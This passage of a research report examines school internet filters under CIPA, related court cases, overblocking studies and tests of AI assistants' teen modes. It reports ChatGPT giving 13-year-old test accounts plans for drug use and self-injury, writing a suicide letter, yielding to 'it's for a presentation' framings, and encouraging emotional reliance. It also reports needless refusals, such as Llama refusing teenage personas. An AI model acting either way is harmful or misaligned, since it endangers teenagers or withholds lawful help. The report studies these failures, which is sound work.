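The government speech theory fits a school's assistant better than its library in one way, because the assistant writes its own replies, while a library lends books written by others, and pupils may take those replies as the school's own words. But nobody at the school sees a reply before the pupil does, so it is hard to treat every reply as an official message. The school's claim is strongest for the instruction itself, because staff wrote it. Even under this theory, other parts of the Constitution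 would still apply, so a school could not block the novel to favour one religion.

A school that won every point in a book removal case would still have trouble punishing a pupil for asking about the book. In Ho's view of dealings with officials, "the citizen gets to ask", even when the government may decline to answer. Pupils have weaker rights than adults, but an ordinary question about a novel does not disrupt the school.

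If the school allowed the discussion only with a parent's permission, the permission slip would be a burden under *Counts*, though Colloton probably would not consider it one. The school would do better to vary the answer by age, so that an eleven-year-old learned what the novel is about and a seventeen-year-old could discuss the scene itself for an essay. A restriction is much easier to justify on grounds of educational suitability when it covers a particular passage for a particular age than when it covers a whole book for the whole school.

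### A private company that does the same

Because OpenAI is a private company, none of these theories would help a pupil who objected if ChatGPT for Teens refused to discuss *The Kite Runner*. OpenAI might even defend the refusal by citing the cases about private newspapers and parade organisers from which Duncan took the idea that choosing is a form of speech.

A company could still use Brennan's distinction to examine its own rules. Leaving a graphic passage out of an answer to a thirteen-year-old is a judgment about suitability, while refusing to discuss a novel because parents might complain about its politics is the kind of decision the *Pico* plurality condemned when a school board made it.

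A state law ordering OpenAI to block the novel would be different, even in Texas, because the state would be coming between a private company and a reader, as the Post Office did in *Lamont*. All ten judges in the *Llano* majority agreed that you may tell the government "it cannot stop you from receiving a book". If courts treat an assistant's answers as speech, the *Llano* ruling would help a teenager challenge that law, even though it allowed the county to remove books from its library shelves.

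Schools often buy software from private companies, which makes responsibility harder to assign. If a school bought an assistant whose maker had already blocked the novel for all minors, no school official would have decided to withhold it, and even the *Pico* plurality did not cover what schools choose to buy. If the school had asked for the block, or refused to switch it off when it could, a pupil would have a better argument that the school made the decision. She would need to see the contract and the settings to know which had happened.

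## What school internet filters must block and what they block in fact

American schools used software to limit pupils' access to information long before they had AI assistants. A web filter checks each page a pupil requests against a list of blocked sites and categories, and blocks any that match. Federal law has pushed schools to use filters since 2000. Later lawsuits and tests show how automatic restrictions on minors can go wrong, and some of the same errors could occur in an AI assistant's teen mode.

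### What the Children's Internet Protection Act requires

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) requires schools to install filters only as a condition of receiving federal money, mainly through E-Rate, a programme that gives schools and libraries discounts on internet service. According to USAC's *CIPA*, a guide from the programme's administrator, the conditions apply to discounts on internet access and on networks inside the building. Under *20 U.S.C. § 7131*, a school without those discounts faces a similar condition if it spends certain federal education funds on getting online. Federal library grants also carry a version of this condition.

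The main provision, U.S. Code's *47 USC 254*, requires the filter to protect against three kinds of "visual depictions":

- obscene images, for users of every age;
- child pornography, also for every age;
- images that are harmful to minors, when a minor is using the computer.

CIPA's definition of "harmful to minors" closely follows the test for material that is obscene as to minors, but covers only pictures. CIPA therefore doesn't require a school to block any text, including a written guide to contraception, an explicit chapter of a novel or a page of advice for gay teenagers. The definition also excludes a diagram in a sex education lesson, because the diagram has serious scientific value for minors.

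Schools that block such pages do so by choice, and CIPA gives them wide discretion. Each school must hold a public hearing or meeting and then adopt an internet safety policy that addresses minors' access to "inappropriate matter". The school board or another local body decides what counts as inappropriate. Federal agencies may not set criteria for that decision or review it.

CIPA defines a minor as someone under 17, so its third category doesn't apply to a seventeen-year-old in her last year of school. OpenAI would still give her the teenagers' version of its assistant.

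Schools, unlike libraries, must also monitor what minors do online and teach them about cyberbullying and appropriate behaviour. Congress did not say what monitoring involves, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, asked for clarification in 2022. In a survey CDT published in 2021, about eight in ten students said they were more careful about what they searched for when they knew their school was monitoring them. Some of that caution is presumably good, but a student may also avoid a search about depression that the filter would have allowed.

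Under the E-Rate rules, an administrator may switch the filter off for an adult who has a lawful purpose, but not for a minor. The rules on library grants, in *20 USC 9134*, let a library switch it off for anyone. A sixteen-year-old at school can ask staff to unblock a page that was blocked by mistake, but she can't have the whole filter turned off.

Under the U.S. Code, a school that knowingly breaks its promise to filter must repay the discounts it received for the period the promise covered. CIPA has no penalty for blocking too much, so a technician who is unsure about a site has a financial reason to block it.

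### Why the Supreme Court upheld the law

The American Library Association led a challenge to CIPA's rules for public libraries, and a three-judge trial court struck them down. In *United States v. American Library Assn., Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, treated filtering as one of the ordinary choices a library makes about its collection. Most libraries don't stock printed pornography, and he saw no reason to judge them more strictly for blocking it online. The trial court had found that filters also blocked thousands of pages that no rational person would call pornographic. Rehnquist answered that a reader could ask a librarian to unblock the page, or an adult could ask to have the filter switched off. He accepted that some people would be too embarrassed to ask, but did not think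 the Constitution protected them from embarrassment.

Rehnquist needed at least one more vote for a majority, and Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer both voted with him, but for narrower reasons that depended on easy unblocking. Kennedy wrote that if a librarian will unblock material for an adult "without significant delay, there is little to this case". He added that an adult could sue if a particular library could not or would not do so. Breyer applied a test close to intermediate scrutiny and asked whether the harm to readers was out of proportion to the law's aims. He thought it was not, because asking a librarian to unblock a page was no harder than requesting a book from closed stacks or from another library.

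Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that readers often don't know what a filter blocks, so they don't know whether it is worth asking for access. He compared the law to keeping part of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms. Justice David Souter, also dissenting, compared it to cutting pages out of an encyclopedia, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. American Library Association*.

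The safeguard that persuaded Kennedy and Breyer was mainly for adults. The case was also about public libraries, so the Court did not decide what a pupil can claim when a school's filter blocks a lawful page about contraception.

### A library that refused to switch off its filter

A lawsuit in rural Washington State soon raised Kennedy's condition. The North Central Regional Library District ran 28 branches, 20 of them with a single librarian. Only one branch had a wall between the children's section and the rest of the library. In 14 local school districts, the branches also served as school libraries. The library district filtered every computer and would not switch the filter off for adults, though it would unblock a page that the filter had put in the wrong category. Three library users and a gun rights group sued.

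A federal judge first asked the state's highest court whether this policy violated the state constitution. In *Bradburn v. N. Cent. Reg'l Library Dist* (2010), the Washington Supreme Court's majority said it did not, because a library has no duty to supply everything that adults may lawfully read. The majority also accepted blocking a whole website over a few pages, reasoning that a library may decline a 300-page book over three pornographic pages. American Libraries' *Ruling* (2010) reports that the vote was 6–3.

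In April 2012 the federal court also ruled for the library. Mauger, in *Internet Filtering in Public Libraries*, called this an extraordinary extension of the 2003 decision, which he read as requiring libraries to unblock material for adults at once. That reading overstates what Kennedy wrote, since he described a possible lawsuit without saying who would win. But Mauger is right that the policy removed the safeguard Kennedy had relied on. The ruling has little force elsewhere. It was unpublished, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) chose not to appeal, as the American Library Association's *ALA FAQ on Library Filtering* explains.

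The case also produced rare evidence on how unblocking works. Over nearly five months, the district received 92 requests to unblock pages. It answered 27 on the same day, 29 the next day and 25 later than that. The record gives no response time for the other 11. A day's delay matters more to a pupil with an essay due the next morning than to an adult browsing for pleasure.

The filter blocked *Women and Guns*, the gun rights group's magazine site, and that error supports Stevens's objection. The library agreed that the block was a mistake, but nobody had reported it before the lawsuit. A school that gets few complaints about its filter can't conclude that the filter makes few mistakes.

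### Camdenton's filter and gay websites

The school district in Camdenton, Missouri, installed its filter to comply with CIPA, according to Cybercrime Review's *Court orders school Internet filtering be disabled due to pro-gay website discrimination* (2012). The software, URL Blacklist, generally put sites that supported gay and transgender people in its "sexuality" category, which the school blocked, and sites that condemned them in its "religion" category, which the school left open. Pupils had to identify themselves to ask the school to unblock a site.

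In 2011 a pupil and several organisations, including PFLAG, a support group for the families of gay people, sued the Camdenton R-III School District in Missouri. They said that its filter blocked 41 websites supportive of LGBT people, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Court orders Mo. district to stop blocking pro-LGBT websites* (2012). In February 2012 the U.S. District Court found that the district was probably engaging in viewpoint discrimination. The district pointed to a short list of supportive sites that pupils could still open, but the judge noted that it gave no evidence of their quality. She gave the district 30 days to stop using the filter as it was configured. Both sides agreed to a final judgment that April, according to the ACLU's *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District*.

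A software company's system of categories was enough to cause this, even if nobody at the school disliked gay people. The school kept using the system after people complained. The court order still allowed the school to block pornography. The ACLU's *Court Orders Missouri School District to Stop Censoring LGBT Websites* pointed out that thousands of other districts did so without blocking sites for their support of gay people.

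*Camdenton* may now be a weaker precedent. Missouri is in the Eighth Circuit, whose April 2026 ruling on Iowa's school libraries lets schools restrict books for legitimate teaching reasons. A school could argue that the same rule should apply to its filter, but it would still have to give a teaching reason for letting students see only one side of an argument.

### Whether the Act covers AI tools

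The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees E-Rate, does not appear to have applied CIPA to AI assistants. In June 2026 it opened a review of how it interprets the law. The FCC's *Ensuring Children's Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026) mentions AI chatbots as a form of screen time but says they are not its focus.

The review could still affect them. At present the FCC applies CIPA only to computers that a school or library owns, so a pupil's own phone is exempt even on the school's wifi. The FCC asks whether the law should cover every device on a network that E-Rate pays for, and whether schools should limit screen time. It also asks whether to revisit a 2011 decision that social networks are not harmful to minors in themselves, under which schools need not block them. In August AASA (2026), the association of school superintendents, summarised the notice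 for its members as a set of questions, none of which changes a school's duties yet.

On a plain reading, CIPA's filtering rule would barely apply to a school's AI assistant, because the rule covers images and an assistant produces mostly text. If the assistant can make pictures, the school would have to protect pupils from obscene ones. The school's duty to monitor pupils' online activities probably extends to their conversations with the assistant, since the statute doesn't limit that duty to images. The school's safety policy must also address "direct electronic communications", a phrase Congress probably meant for people talking to each other.

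CIPA lets local bodies decide which subjects are inappropriate, so the FCC could not order schools to block chatbots that discuss sex or drugs on that ground. New York City's schools used this freedom when they blocked ChatGPT in January 2023 over concerns about its accuracy and its effects on learning, then reversed the decision that May.

### How often filters block the wrong pages

A filter can overblock, withholding material that the rule allows, or underblock, letting through material that the rule forbids. The most careful study of both in schools and libraries is now mostly of historical interest. For *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (JAMA, 2002), Caroline Richardson and colleagues imitated teenagers' searches, running 24 on health topics and 6 for pornography. They sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic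 sites and about 1,000 others, then tested seven filters on these sites, each at two or three levels of strictness.

| Setting | Health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Moderate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting would have blocked about 20 more of the pornographic sites in the sample than the loosest, but also more than 500 additional health sites. A school's choice of setting affected what pupils could read much more than its choice of product. At the loosest setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%.

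The filters also made more errors on some subjects than on others. Even at the loosest setting, they blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches on subjects such as condoms, safe sex and homosexuality. The average error rate can be low even when the rate is high on the subjects teenagers may find hardest to ask an adult about.

In 2003 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Online Policy Group, which campaign for online rights, tested two school filters on nearly a million pages found by searching for topics in state curricula. The filters blocked at least one page by mistake for every page they blocked correctly. Both groups opposed CIPA, but the result is plausible because searches on schoolwork turn up little pornography.

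The Washington Supreme Court recounts that each side in the Washington library case hired an expert to measure the filter's errors. The plaintiffs' expert ran 100,000 random .com domains through the filter. It blocked 536 pages as pornography or adult material, and 64 of those blocks (12%) were wrong. Among 100,000 .org domains, which charities often use, 49 of 207 blocks (24%) were wrong. The library's expert examined about 60,000 addresses that library users had requested in one week. The filter blocked 289 whole pages, and he judged 20 of those blocks (7%) to be errors. It also blocked 1,406 small images within pages, and more than half of those blocks were mistakes. Both experts could be right, because one tested random domains and the other tested addresses that library users had requested.

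Those tests date from before 2010, when filters relied heavily on the text of a page. The trial court in the 2003 case found that no company it heard from used image recognition to sort sites. Makers of school filters now advertise AI that classifies pages as pupils open them. Nobody appears to have repeated Richardson's test on these products, so their error rates are largely unknown.

*Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), by Tara García Mathewson of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, is based on filtering records from 16 school districts in 11 states. She found that schools blocked sex education, information about abortion and support for gay and transgender teenagers, including suicide prevention sites. Pupils also ran into blocks while doing ordinary research. Unlike a laboratory test, the records show what was blocked in real schools. But the districts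 were not a random sample, and a log of blocked requests doesn't show what share of them were mistakes. Some requests were blocked because the district had chosen to block the category, not because the software made a mistake.

For its 2023 report *Off Task*, CDT surveyed about 1,000 high school students and a similar number of teachers. About seven in ten students said that filters sometimes made it hard to finish schoolwork, and roughly a third of teachers said their school restricted content about gay and transgender people. People remember the blocks that annoyed them, and teachers may not know their filter's settings, so these answers are a better measure of frustration than of error. Even so, a filter that commonly interferes with homework is blocking far more than the pictures CIPA names.

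School filters can also apply at home, because CIPA covers any computer the school owns. The FCC quotes an estimate that about 90% of middle and high school classrooms have a device for every pupil. Where pupils take these devices home, the filter most restricts those with no other computer, the inequality that librarians complain about.

### Why most blocks can be mistakes

A filter with a modest error rate can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose pupils make 10,000 requests, 1% of them for forbidden material, and the filter blocks 90% of the forbidden requests and 5% of the rest. It then blocks 90 forbidden requests and 495 permitted ones.

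| | Forbidden | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 blocks, 495 (about 85%) are mistakes. Allowed requests outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so the filter makes many mistakes by blocking even a small share of the allowed ones, although it looks accurate on each kind of request. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

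The figures are fairly realistic for the early filters. At moderate settings, the filters Richardson tested caught 90% of pornography and blocked 5% of health sites. The trial court in the library case found that 1% to 2% of the web was sexually explicit. But health sites are harder to classify than most pages, so a filter would probably block less than 5% of pages such as recipes and football scores. The filter in the Washington case wrongly blocked only 64 of 100,000 .com domains, which is why only 12% of the .com domains it blocked were mistakes.

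A pupil with a legitimate question cares that the filter will stop her one time in 20. The 85% figure matters to a teacher who receives an alert every time the filter blocks a page, because treating each alert as misconduct would usually mean accusing an innocent pupil. Schools face this problem in practice because they have a duty to monitor.

### Whether filters reduce what teenagers see

Whether overblocking is justified may depend on whether filters keep teenagers from harmful material. The best-known research on this is a 2017 study of home filters by Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the University of Oxford, published in the *Journal of Pediatrics*. It drew on interviews with 515 British children aged 12 to 15 and a parent or carer of each. Children whose parents used filters were no less likely than other children to report upsetting experiences online.

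They followed this with *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), which looked specifically at pornography and other sexual content. One part used a survey of more than 18,000 children aged 11 to 16 across Europe. The other, whose analysis plan the researchers registered in advance, studied about 1,000 British children aged 12 to 15. Having a filter at home explained less than 0.5% of the variation in whether children had seen sexual material. The researchers estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one child from seeing it.

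These studies can't show that filters do nothing. Parents may install a filter because their child has already been looking at pornography, which would hide some of its benefit. The children also reported everything they had seen, including on friends' phones, which a home filter doesn't cover. Including that exposure makes it harder to judge how well the software works, but it belongs in a measure of how well a filter protects a child, because a filter on a laptop has little effect on what a child sees on a phone.

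School filters may work better during lessons, when pupils have fewer devices to choose from and an adult is in the room, but they still miss some material. The FCC cites a 2023 Common Sense Media survey in which some teenagers said they had seen pornography during the school day, even on school-owned devices. No one seems to have tested whether pupils at schools with stricter filters see harmful material less often overall.

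### Which failures an AI assistant inherits

An assistant that reads a whole question should avoid the crudest mistakes of old filters. Those filters could mistake a page about breast cancer for pornography because the two shared some words, and they could not recognise an explicit picture without text beside it. Current AI models can usually tell medical writing from pornography and can interpret pictures. An assistant also decides one answer at a time, so it need not refuse everything on a subject because of one unsuitable detail, whereas a filter can block a whole site because of one page.

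URL Blacklist classified sites supporting gay people as sexual and sites condemning them as religious. If a company's policy or training examples made the same association, a more capable model would only apply it more consistently. Richardson's results suggest checking for this problem in sexual health and homosexuality, where the filters' errors were concentrated. Tests of whether assistants refuse teenagers too often should report results for those subjects separately.

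The base-rate effect also applies to AI assistants, as it does to any system that looks for something rare. Suppose an assistant still catches 90% of forbidden requests but wrongly refuses only 0.1% of allowed ones. If 1% of requests are forbidden, about one refusal in ten will be a mistake, a much better result than the filter's. But if only one request in 10,000 is forbidden, then out of a million requests the assistant will refuse 90 of the 100 forbidden ones and about 1,000 allowed ones, so roughly 92% of its refusals will be mistakes. A company that adds rules against very rare dangers should therefore expect most of the resulting refusals to be wrong, even with a good model. A few wrong refusals may be acceptable if the danger is death and the assistant offers help when it refuses.

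A pupil who gets a wrong refusal from an assistant can appeal by explaining what she meant and may have her answer in seconds, while the library users in Washington often waited a day or more. But if the assistant still refuses, she has no librarian to overrule it. Kennedy and Breyer were satisfied with library filters because a librarian could switch them off, whereas a teen mode can be switched off only for users who can prove they are adults.

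Teenagers can also get round an assistant's restrictions much as they get round filters, by using a different device or chatbot. A strict teen mode may then protect few of the teenagers who are determined to find something, and keep harmless information from those who accept the first refusal.

Finally, an assistant's mistakes are harder for outsiders to find than a filter's. When a filter blocks a page, it usually displays a notice and records the block, and journalists can request a public school's records under state law, as García Mathewson did. An assistant can give a vaguer answer without any notice, and public records laws don't cover a private company's logs. Researchers who want to know what ChatGPT withholds from a fifteen-year-old have to ask it questions themselves and compare its answers with those it gives an adult.

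## Whether assistants refuse teenagers too much or too little

The simplest way to learn what an assistant tells teenagers is to pose as a teenager. Most researchers who have done this were looking for harmful answers. Very few have looked for cases where a teenager should have received a harmless answer and didn't. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a result from 2025 may describe a system that teenagers can no longer use.

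### Posing as a thirteen-year-old in 2025

The best-known test is *Fake friend* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation. The Center opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, one with mental health problems, one with an eating disorder and one interested in drugs and alcohol. Researchers held conversations of up to two hours on each account, working from 20 prepared prompts.

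The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of these conversations. According to its report, carried by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), ChatGPT usually gave a warning and then a detailed personal plan for drug use, calorie restriction or self-injury. It also wrote a suicide letter to a child's parents.

When ChatGPT refused, the researchers could often get an answer by saying that the question was for a presentation or a friend. A pupil preparing a talk for health class would truthfully say the same thing. If OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from accepting that explanation, the pupil would be refused too, yet the change would count as an improvement on a test that measures only harmful answers.

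In a second stage, researchers sent the prompts through OpenAI's API, its channel for software developers. They classed 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) as harmful, which is the Center's headline figure. Eating disorder prompts had the highest rate, 66%, according to Altiorem's *Fake friend*, a summary of the report. Education Week (2025) reports that 47% of the harmful responses led to a follow-up message encouraging more of the same behaviour.

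The 53% figure therefore describes how a mid-2025 model without a teen mode answered prompts the Center had written to be risky, not what an account registered to a 13-year-old received. OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the Associated Press published its story.

That November, Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford laboratory reported on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. The assistants had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide, but they often failed to recognise other conditions. In Common Sense Media's full assessment, the testers describe "missed breadcrumbs", clear signs of a crisis that an assistant overlooked while discussing a medical explanation or a side issue.

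Companies run similar tests on each other's assistants. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Meta's contractors used fake teenage accounts to question ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI.

### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

The most detailed test of a current teen mode is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026. Testers sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them between 13 July and 17 August, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Most of the test accounts had a stated age from 13 to 17.

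The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigned for New York's chatbot law. The Institute also takes money from some of the companies whose products it rates, as its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses. These interests could bias its ratings in different directions, but it publishes enough figures for readers to judge much of the work themselves.

Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers using accounts registered to 13-year-olds recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply to those 201.

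| What the response did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The averages combine subjects with very different results. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% on depression and from 88% to 77% on suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% on drugs and alcohol. The Institute requires 95% on the most severe harms and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

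Nearly all of these failures were omissions, so OpenAI could raise most of the scores in the table without withholding anything ChatGPT now tells teenagers. The Institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or sexual roleplay. The Institute's clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound. In one conversation, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories, recognised that her fluttering heartbeat after purging was dangerous, and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and see a doctor.

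ChatGPT did worse on companion features, where the case for restricting minors is strongest. The Institute ran 168 prompts about friendship and feelings before and after the launch, and most of the answers were nearly the same. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied both times, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It refused openly romantic roleplay, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner. It also said it would not act out a scene with a gun, then did so in the next sentence.

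Some of the Institute's standards are debatable. For example, it objects to "I'm glad you told me" because the phrase implies a feeling, but a boy who has just admitted that he cuts himself may need to hear something like that.

The restriction on schoolwork was very weak. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, though it usually suggested Study Mode first. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments.

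The parental alerts were unreliable. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to a parent's account and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Four alerts arrived during the main tests, on accounts where testers had been having such conversations for weeks. OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That explains some of the missing alerts, but Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, a first-hand account from the Institute, says alerts also failed on accounts that had been linked for well over three hours.

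The comparison can't show that the teen mode caused the changes. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models on 6 August, near the end of the first round of tests, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during the second. Responses also became about half as long, which may account for some of the missing hotlines, and their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to almost tenth. The Institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

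### OpenAI's own scores

A system card is a company's report on how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), dated 6 August, was the first to include separate results for minors. OpenAI took difficult examples derived from real conversations and scored how well each model's responses followed the company's rules for teenagers, with 1 as the best possible score.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
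|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 0.725 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | 0.810 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

The newer models scored lowest on eating disorders, the subject on which the Center for Countering Digital Hate had recorded its highest rate of harmful answers a year earlier. OpenAI chose cases that were hard for its models, so the score doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles a fifth of ordinary questions about food. OpenAI also called the results "gains" while saying they showed no statistically significant differences, and it didn't give the number of prompts behind each score.

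The same card also reports a statistically significant decline on self-harm in simulated long conversations with users of no particular age. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI said it had seen no such decline in trials with real users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. The October *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, also has an under-18 section. The Institute finished testing in September, so its results don't cover GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.2, which followed in November.

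### Why a refusal score can't show what teenagers lose

Academic researchers usually measure child safety with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In the simplest kind, researchers write prompts that a model ought to refuse when a child sends them, run the prompts through several models, and count the refusals. MinorBench, which Shaun Khoo and colleagues released in March 2025, tests six models this way. In *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), Jiao, Murali and colleagues used 200 prompts designed to provoke bad answers, divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and graded refusals from 0 to 5. They found serious weaknesses in models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

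A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a benchmark of this kind. Suppose two assistants each refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but one answers 98 of 100 ordinary health questions and the other only 40. Their safety scores would be identical because the test includes no ordinary questions. OpenAI's under-18 scores have the same limitation, since a needless refusal doesn't break any of the rules they measure.

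Researchers have tested for some time whether assistants refuse adults too much. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, includes 250 safe prompts that an overcautious model might refuse, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. None of the well-known child benchmarks has an equivalent set of questions that an assistant should answer for a fifteen-year-old.

Newer benchmarks are broader, though most still test for harm. *SproutBench* (2025) covers 20 kinds of risk and 47 fairly small models. Models that scored higher on interactivity tended to adapt less well to a child's age. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on invented Chinese scenarios. It warns that a good score doesn't make a model suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

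The most useful exception is KID-Bench, a benchmark for children aged 7 to 11 from *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026). Another language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 and deducts marks for answers that are vague, shame the child or offer only a hotline, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. Scores rose by 8.6–46.8% when the wording hinted that a child was asking, and by a further 9.9–30.4% when the prompt gave an age. But a good answer for a nine-year-old may have far too little detail for a sixteen-year-old, so testing answers to teenagers would require a new rubric.

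Companies may also train models to do well on the subjects that benchmarks cover. *LUCid* (2026) tested whether assistants use the information they have about a person. When models had information that the user was a teenager, they handled requests for explicit content almost perfectly but did badly at choosing suitable films and television programmes. Gemini helped with some requests involving alcohol and refused others, although it had information each time that the user was underage. When such a model refuses a teenager's request, the refusal may be due as much to chance as to policy.

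### The little evidence on overblocking

No published study appears to have measured how much lawful information a teen mode withholds, on any subject. A few results address closely related questions.

The Institute judged ChatGPT's advice on coming out and puberty "generally age-appropriate", which suggests that it answers teenagers' questions on two subjects that school filters often blocked. The Institute didn't compare those answers with what an adult would get, so they could have been age-appropriate but incomplete. It also found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. Teenagers who see a helpline under every answer may start to ignore helplines, although adding them isn't overblocking.

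The Institute couldn't distinguish the answers given to accounts registered to 13-year-olds from those given to accounts registered to 17-year-olds. Either the younger users are getting answers meant for near-adults or the older ones are getting answers simplified for children, and the Institute's figures don't show which.

The clearest recorded case of a model refusing because of age comes from an experiment with another purpose. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a questionnaire about abortion stigma while playing 627 invented personas. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, refused for 21 of the 35 personas aged 15 to 18 (60%), compared with 8% to 10% of all personas. In some refusals, the model's stated reason was that the prompt "involves a minor". No other model in the experiment refused.

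Llama was impersonating teenagers rather than answering them, and its refusals also varied with race and education, so age may not explain the whole difference. Still, a questionnaire about attitudes to abortion contains nothing that could hurt a seventeen-year-old, and a harm benchmark would never detect this sort of mistaken refusal.

Some young people have described losing access altogether. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) collects users' accounts of companion chatbots that restricted minors. One wrote that an app had helped with their mental health, "but now I cannot use it because I am still a minor". Another described a chatbot that continued sexual roleplay after being told the user was underage. These accounts can't show how common either experience is, but they suggest that companion chatbots can restrict minors too much or too little.

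OpenAI reported in the Astra card that the model handles harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless requests and adding fewer judgmental caveats. Those results are for users in general, and the under-18 section gives no figure for needless refusals, although OpenAI could presumably measure them by running the same harmless requests through a teenager's account.

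### How a matched-account test would work

Outside researchers could fill this gap by asking the same questions from teenage and adult accounts and comparing the answers. They should start with real questions from young people, drawn from library reference desks, school nurses and exam syllabuses. The set should cover contraception, sexuality, gender, drugs, violent history and novels with difficult scenes, with questions about algebra and cooking as a control. It should also include requests that an assistant ought to refuse, so that the researchers can measure both how often it refuses too much and how often it refuses too little on the same accounts.

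Each question would go to accounts with registered ages of 13, 17 and 30, in new chats on the same day, with the same subscription and with memory off. The adult accounts should have passed an age check, because otherwise a week of questions about puberty might lead OpenAI to treat them as teenagers' accounts. Half of the questions should mention the user's age, because KID-Bench shows that wording alone can change an answer, and the researchers need to separate that effect from the effect of the account.

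Two adult accounts would also have to be compared with each other, since models often answer the same question differently on different tries. Suppose 500 questions give these results:

| | Teenager gets a full answer | Teenager does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Adult gets a full answer** | 430 | 40 |
| **Adult does not** | 10 | 20 |

If chance alone explained the difference, the 40 and the 10 would be about equal. The gap of 30 suggests that the teen mode kept teenagers from getting full answers to about 6% of the questions. Researchers should report results for contraception and sexuality separately, as with school filters.

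Researchers also need to ask many questions before they can trust a finding of no lost answers. If they find none among 300 questions about contraception, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%.

Librarians and clinicians would grade the answers without knowing which account each came from. For each question, librarians would list in advance the facts that a complete answer needs, and clinicians would mark any that could endanger a teenager. Two people should grade every answer, and the researchers should publish how often the two graders agreed.

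Graders would need more than two categories. An assistant that gives a short first answer isn't withholding anything if the teenager can get the rest by asking, so graders should ask a follow-up question about every incomplete answer before scoring it. If the assistant still leaves out the facts, the grader would record whether it said it was withholding something.

The clinicians would sometimes approve of withholding information from teenagers. The Institute's reviewers praised ChatGPT for refusing to tell a 13-year-old how few calories she could live on, while a librarian might have marked the same answer as incomplete. Publishing both the clinicians' and the librarians' grades would show how much information is withheld from teenagers for medical reasons.

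## How well a service can tell who is under 18

A teen mode affects only the accounts that a company treats as belonging to minors. If the company misjudges a user's age, a thirteen-year-old may get the adult assistant or a forty-year-old may get the teen mode. The company can make either mistake rarer by accepting more of the other, but to reduce both at once it usually has to collect more personal information.

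### Stated age and documents

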